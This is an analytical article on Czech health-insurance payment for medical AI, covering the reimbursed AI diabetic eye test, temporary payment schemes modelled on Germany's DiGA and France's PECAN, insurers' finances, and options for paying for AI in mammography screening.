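A new code would change little for patients who stay in hospital. Insurers pay for most stays by case, under a system called CZ-DRG. It groups patients with similar diagnoses and treatment, and gives each group a weight that reflects its average cost. The hospital receives that weight multiplied by its base rate, however many scans the patient had.

If an insurer pays a hospital 100,000 crowns for a stroke case and the hospital uses stroke software that costs 500 crowns per patient, the payment stays the same and the hospital covers the 500 crowns itself. If the software helps a patient go home a day earlier, the hospital keeps what it saves on staff and supplies. If it prevents a lasting disability, most of the financial benefit goes to the insurer, the family and the state, which would otherwise pay for years of care.

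Case payments could eventually reflect the cost of AI, because their weights are based on hospitals' actual costs. But this takes years, and the weights are averages. If half of hospitals used the software, the weight would rise by about half of the software's cost, and hospitals without it would receive the same increase.

Insurers pay for outpatient imaging per examination, so software that shortens MRI scans can raise a hospital's income. Even this gain may not last, because the ministry's explanatory report set out lower payments for MRI in 2026. The ministry forecast that spending on outpatient radiology would fall by 0.6 per cent, to 3.67 billion crowns, even though it expected more care in the laboratory and imaging segment as a whole. A hospital that bought the software expecting stable prices loses part of its gain to the insurers.

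### The eye test that insurers pay for

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices, and treatment is better at preventing loss of sight than at restoring it. Only 60 per cent of Czech patients with diabetes have regular examinations by an eye specialist, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* (Němčanský, Studnička and colleagues, 2023). The Czech diabetologist Kvapil also noted in *Diagnostika diabetické retinopatie* that the country was not meeting its recommendation of one examination a year. The AI test uses a picture of the retina taken at the diabetologist's practice, without the usual eye drops.

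ZP Škoda's *Informace pro poskytovatele v odbornosti 103*, an undated notice from one of the smaller insurers, sets out how diabetologists bill for the test:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Codes | 13117 for a positive result, 13118 for a negative one, 13119 for an unreadable one |
| Payment | 780 crowns for both eyes |
| Frequency | Once a year |
| Equipment | Digital retinal camera costing at least 500,000 crowns, and software certified in class II |
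| Staff | Certificate from the Czech Diabetes Society |
| Patients left out | Those with known retinopathy, or with a clouded eye, such as an advanced cataract |

The notice gives the price in crowns, not points, so the yearly change in the value of a point should not affect it. At 1.20 crowns per point, 780 crowns would equal 650 points. VZP created all three codes outside the ministry's list, so their names include "VZP", and other insurers adopted them. Válková dates the first payments to about three years ago, but Němčanský and colleagues, writing in 2023, date the codes to 2022.

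The rules are mostly well designed. A practice gets the same amount whether or not the software finds disease, so it has no financial reason to prefer either result. The limit of one test a year prevents needless repetition. ZP Škoda also caps its total payment for unreadable results at 10 per cent of what it pays for readable ones. A practice with 1,000 readable tests can therefore charge for up to 100 unreadable ones. If it has 150, it misses out on 39,000 crowns for the other 50, which gives it a good reason to train the nurse who takes the pictures.

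The minimum price of the camera is harder to defend. It excludes any cheaper camera that takes equally good pictures, and a practice needs 642 tests to earn back 500,000 crowns, before it pays for software and staff. Large diabetes practices can do this in a year or two. A small one may never earn the money back, although its patients may live furthest from an eye specialist. Requiring a minimum image quality instead would serve the purpose better.

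Insurers also began paying before the rest of the system was ready. At the time of a 2023 review, guidelines did not yet support the use of neural networks, and eye specialists were not prepared for a sudden increase in referrals. A positive result doesn't help a patient who then waits too long for treatment. In the review, Němčanský and colleagues proposed adding a code for eye specialists and later one for general practitioners, who see many diabetes patients that never visit a diabetologist.

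iROZHLAS (2026) reported in November that the test was covered throughout the country, and that Czechia had been the first country in the world to introduce such a system. The second claim needs a qualification. American doctors have had a billing code for AI eye screening, CPT 92229, since 2021. Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR* passes on one company's statement that its test is fully reimbursable under that code. Czechia may have been the first to cover the test through public insurance for the whole population, but it was not the first to have a code.

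The eye test suited its own code because it lets diabetologists provide a service that previously required a visit to another doctor. An AI program for chest X-rays, by contrast, usually adds a second opinion to a reading that the insurer already pays for. Insurers could use their own bills to check whether the eye test has worked. They would calculate the share of patients with diabetes who now have either this test or a specialist's examination each year, and compare it with the earlier 60 per cent.

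### Does a new procedure take three to five years?

Kajzar estimated on Root.cz that a new procedure takes three to five years to get from approval to the payment decree, but didn't explain where the estimate comes from. The law doesn't require such a wait. The ministry can amend the list every year and issues a payment decree every year, so insurers could in principle start paying in January for a procedure it approved the previous spring. The estimate is more plausible for the whole process, including the time doctors need to prepare a proposal and persuade the working group.

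The eye test allows a rough check of Kajzar's range. A working group for a pilot project on early detection of diabetic eye disease first met on 14 March 2018, according to Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Zápis z 1. zasedání Pracovní skupiny* (2018). VZP's codes followed in 2022, about four years later, which is in the middle of the range. But the group was planning a pilot, not a code for AI, and VZP then avoided the ministry's list. A single case also can't show that such a delay is typical, only that it is realistic.

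The ministry expects to move much faster on breast and lung cancer screening, where it has promised to make AI reading compulsory within two years by changing the list. Much of the usual delay therefore probably comes from disagreements, low priority and the time needed to prepare proposals, all of which the ministry can influence without a new law.

Certification takes 12 to 18 months and payment another three to five years, so the vendor of a new program would wait four to six and a half years for regular income from insurers. By then the vendor would probably be selling a different version. The chance of payment within a year of reaching the market, promised in the Tribune.cz teaser, would shorten that wait by at least two years.

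### The fast route

The strategy proposes to reverse part of the order, so that payment starts before a tool has been shown to help patients. As Kajzar describes it, a digital tool that meets basic safety and regulatory conditions would receive temporary payment while doctors use it in ordinary care and data is collected on its benefit to patients. The payment would become permanent if the tool helps them and end if it doesn't.

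Czechia already has something similar for highly innovative medicines. Insurers can pay for such a medicine for three years, with a possible extension of two, while the manufacturer collects more evidence. The manufacturer also takes on obligations in case the medicine fails to win permanent payment. The ministry could adapt this model to AI, but software raises some different questions:

- Who sets the price during the trial? If the vendor sets it freely, insurers carry most of the risk.
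- Does an update restart the trial? A vendor may release several versions in three years.
- Who collects the data? A hospital will do it badly if nobody pays for the work.
- What counts as success? The ministry and the vendor need to agree on a measure and a threshold in advance, or almost any result will look good enough to one of them.
- What happens at the end? A hospital that has trained its staff and connected the program will press for an extension, even if the evidence is poor.

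To oblige every insurer to pay, the ministry would probably also have to change the public insurance act or at least the list of health procedures. Insurers could start paying sooner by using temporary voluntary codes like those for the eye test. The strategy introduces a single procedure for assessing payment, Domácí Politika reported, but leaves the payment rules to the action plans.

### What the November memorandum adds

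The insurers' most recent commitment is the November memorandum on new treatments, which Kapuciánová described. VZP and the Association of Health Insurance Companies (SZP), which represents the other insurers, signed it with the ministry and ČLS JEP. It provides for joint assessments, with pilots where evidence is lacking, and these could become the assessment stage of the fast route. The memorandum also covers inpatient care, so it suits AI in hospitals better than a scheme for patients' apps would.

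The memorandum gives little assurance of payment. Kapuciánová reports no deadlines, required level of evidence or budget. Each insurer still decides for itself, as SZP's president, Martin Balada, stressed. A hospital could therefore receive payment for some patients but not for others in the same ward.

The signatories also seem to expect different things. Štěpán Svačina, who chairs ČLS JEP, said that evidence of effectiveness and safety must be decisive, and VZP's director, Ivan Duškov, wanted a demonstrable benefit that public insurance can afford. Temporary payment, however, is for tools whose benefit nobody has fully demonstrated yet. The partners can reconcile it with these demands by limiting the number of patients and the total cost of each pilot, but they need to set those limits before the first vendor applies.

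### What Germany and France pay for

In a commentary on the strategy, Kajzar cites the German DiGA and French PECAN schemes as successful models of temporary payment. Both are precedents, but neither was designed for software that reads images in a hospital.

Germany's DiGA are health apps that a doctor can prescribe and public insurers pay for, including programs for insomnia, depression and back pain. An app must be a certified medical device in one of the lower risk classes or, since 2024, class IIb, and must meet rules on security, data protection and compatibility. The patient has to use it, alone or with a doctor. The German regulator has three months to assess an application. An app without sufficient proof of benefit can enter on trial for a year, which can be extended by up to another year.

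Germany had admitted nearly 70 apps by the end of 2024, and its insurers had spent roughly 230 million euros on them since 2020. Most apps had entered on trial, and several later left the list. Makers can largely choose their own price for the first year. These prices averaged more than 500 euros, but the average fell to less than half of that after negotiations with insurers. Insurers thus tended to pay the highest price when they knew least about an app's benefit. From 2026, a 2024 law ties part of the price to results.

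France's PECAN, which began in 2023, covers digital therapies and the remote monitoring of patients. A product needs a CE mark, early evidence that it is likely to help, and proof that it meets the state's technical standards. Temporary payment lasts one year and can't be renewed, and the maker must apply for regular payment within that year. The state sets a flat rate, which protects insurers from the problem seen in Germany. Only a few products entered in the first two years, perhaps because one year is short and makers need good data at the start.

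By these measures, calling the German and French schemes "successful" overstates their results. The German scheme has brought many apps to patients, but at a high initial price, while the French one has kept costs under control but admitted few products.

Image-reading software would fit either scheme badly. The hospital buys it for everyone who has an X-ray, so a doctor doesn't prescribe it to one person for three months. Patients don't use it themselves and usually don't know that it exists. An app's maker can ask users whether they sleep better, but the benefit of a chest X-ray program depends on the radiologist, the machine and what happens to patients afterwards. A trial year would be long enough to count false alarms and further examinations, but not the cancers that screening missed, which took nearly five years to count in the Swedish trial.

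Other Czech products would suit these models much better, such as the virtual reality rehabilitation after a stroke that Volný described to the University of Ostrava. Patients could borrow a headset and exercise at home. Insurers don't pay for this yet, but a process to introduce codes is under way. Patients use the product themselves, for a limited time and a known condition, and a therapist can measure the result within months.

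### Insurers short of reserves

Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. In its explanatory report, the ministry expected them to enter 2026 with 41.7 billion crowns in their accounts, down from 47.7 billion a year earlier, and to run a deficit of 15.5 billion during the year. This would leave about 26 billion, or less than 5 per cent of a year's spending, while the ministry considers 10 per cent safe. The ministry warned that several insurers could start paying providers late.

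Insurers expected an even larger gap of almost 20 billion, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Moderní medicína* (2025). Balada said in an interview there in November 2025 that one of his association's members was already paying some bills days or weeks late. The gap figures were forecasts, and the state has since found more money. A headline in Domácí Politika on 6 November 2026 gave the increase in its contributions for children, pensioners and others as 13, presumably billion crowns.

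Balada's account of one-day surgery is also the insurers' best argument against paying for AI too readily. Insurers supported one-day surgery because patients who go home the same day should cost less than patients who stay in hospital. Three years before the interview, it entered the payment decree at prices well above what insurers had wanted to pay. Hospitals did not close the beds it was supposed to make unnecessary, so insurers paid for the new service and for much of the old capacity. The same could happen with AI if insurers pay for a program that saves radiologists' time but keep paying for the same amount of that time.

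Balada wants the decree to guarantee only a minimum, for example last year's payment, and to leave the rest to negotiation. For AI, this would let insurers reward hospitals that use good tools and refuse to pay for poor ones. It would also put small hospitals at a disadvantage, because they can't negotiate with VZP as equals.

Insurers are more enthusiastic about AI that saves them money directly. After a pilot in dermatology and gastroenterology, VZP plans to use AI in 2027 to check bills for care worth over 40 billion crowns, according to Domácí Politika's *VZP nasadí umělou inteligenci na kontrolu účtů od lékařů* (2026). VZP promises to save billions. Saving even two billion would mean rejecting or preventing one in every twenty crowns of the billing it checks, so the target is ambitious. If VZP met it, a small part of the savings would pay for a lot of medical AI.

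The ministry can answer that the software is cheap compared with the rest of healthcare. At the assumed price of 50 crowns per examination, AI for 800,000 screening mammograms would cost 40 million crowns a year. That is less than one crown in 10,000 of the 555.7 billion the ministry forecast for all insured health services in 2026. Public payment would also mean that women no longer had to pay extra for AI or go without it. The cost argument is weaker for dozens of tools at once, because each adds the costs of its own connection, training and follow-up examinations.

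Vendors can fairly point out that a small company has to stay in business until insurers start paying. Insurers want evidence from Czech practice, but hospitals are slow to buy a tool that insurers don't pay for, so the evidence doesn't get collected. Vendors can lend hospitals the tool for free, but this favours companies with wealthy investors. Temporary payment would give a small company with a good product an income while it collects the evidence.

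A hospital has the strongest claim to public money for an AI tool when it pays for the tool but others benefit, for example when AI finds a lung tumour early. Its claim is weaker when the tool lets it scan more paying patients or cuts paperwork.

### What each way of paying rewards

| Way of paying | Behaviour it rewards | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate code | Offering a test to more patients | Tests that nobody needs |
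| Supplement to an existing examination | Running the software on every image | Doctors ignore the output |
| Higher payment per hospital case | Cheap tools that shorten stays | Hospitals take the money and buy nothing |
| Payment by result | Finding more disease, or avoiding needless examinations | Hospitals choose easy patients, or earn money by luck |
| No separate payment | Tools that save staff time or increase income | Hospitals neglect tools that only help patients |
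| AI as a condition of payment | Buying any tool that qualifies | The cheapest tool wins |

The ministry has chosen the last of these for cancer screening. It wants to add AI reading to the list of health procedures, so that insurers would no longer pay for a screening examination without it. Vojtěch told Vitalia.cz that AI should replace the second reading by a doctor, which would free some staff capacity (Válková). If the second reading takes a minute, replacing it for 800,000 mammograms a year would free about 13,000 hours, the working time of seven or eight radiologists. Insurers could then pay for the software from the money that now covers the second reading.

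This is the cheapest option for insurers but the riskiest for patients if the ministry gets it wrong. The ministry would also have to drop the screening standard's requirement for two radiologists. The Olomouc trial is testing this change and should end in October 2028. The two-year promise is due at about the same time, so the ministry may have to commit itself before it knows the result.

A condition also prevents gradual change. Lukáš Lambert of Motol University Hospital, who helped prepare the strategy, told Válková that the overwhelming majority of sites already use AI, though he may have been speaking of radiology in general. In July, Daneš had put the figure for mammography at about 30 per cent. If that estimate is still close, most mammography sites would have to buy a tool by the deadline or lose their income from screening, and vendors would know this when they set their prices.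 The ministry could protect the sites by negotiating a maximum national price first, and protect patients by setting a minimum sensitivity and a maximum false-alarm rate.

Payment by result would reward or penalise centres partly by chance. If AI helped as much as in Sweden, a centre that screens 5,000 women a year would find seven more cancers on top of the usual 31 or so. An insurer could pay 36,000 crowns for each additional cancer, which would roughly cover a licence costing 250,000 crowns a year. But the number of cancers found at such a centre can easily vary by 11 in either direction by chance alone, so its payment could vary by about 400,000 crowns for reasons unrelated to the software. The centre would also earn more by finding harmless tumours. Results are a better basis for deciding whether to keep paying for a tool nationally than for paying a single centre.

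A two-part supplement would probably work best for a trial period. An insurer could pay 40 crowns for each mammogram that AI reads and another 40 once the centre has reported the tool's version, its result and the final diagnosis. This would cost at most 64 million crowns a year for all 800,000 examinations. A centre with 5,000 examinations would receive 200,000 crowns for using the tool, which is 50,000 less than its licence costs, so it would make a profit only if it also sent the data.
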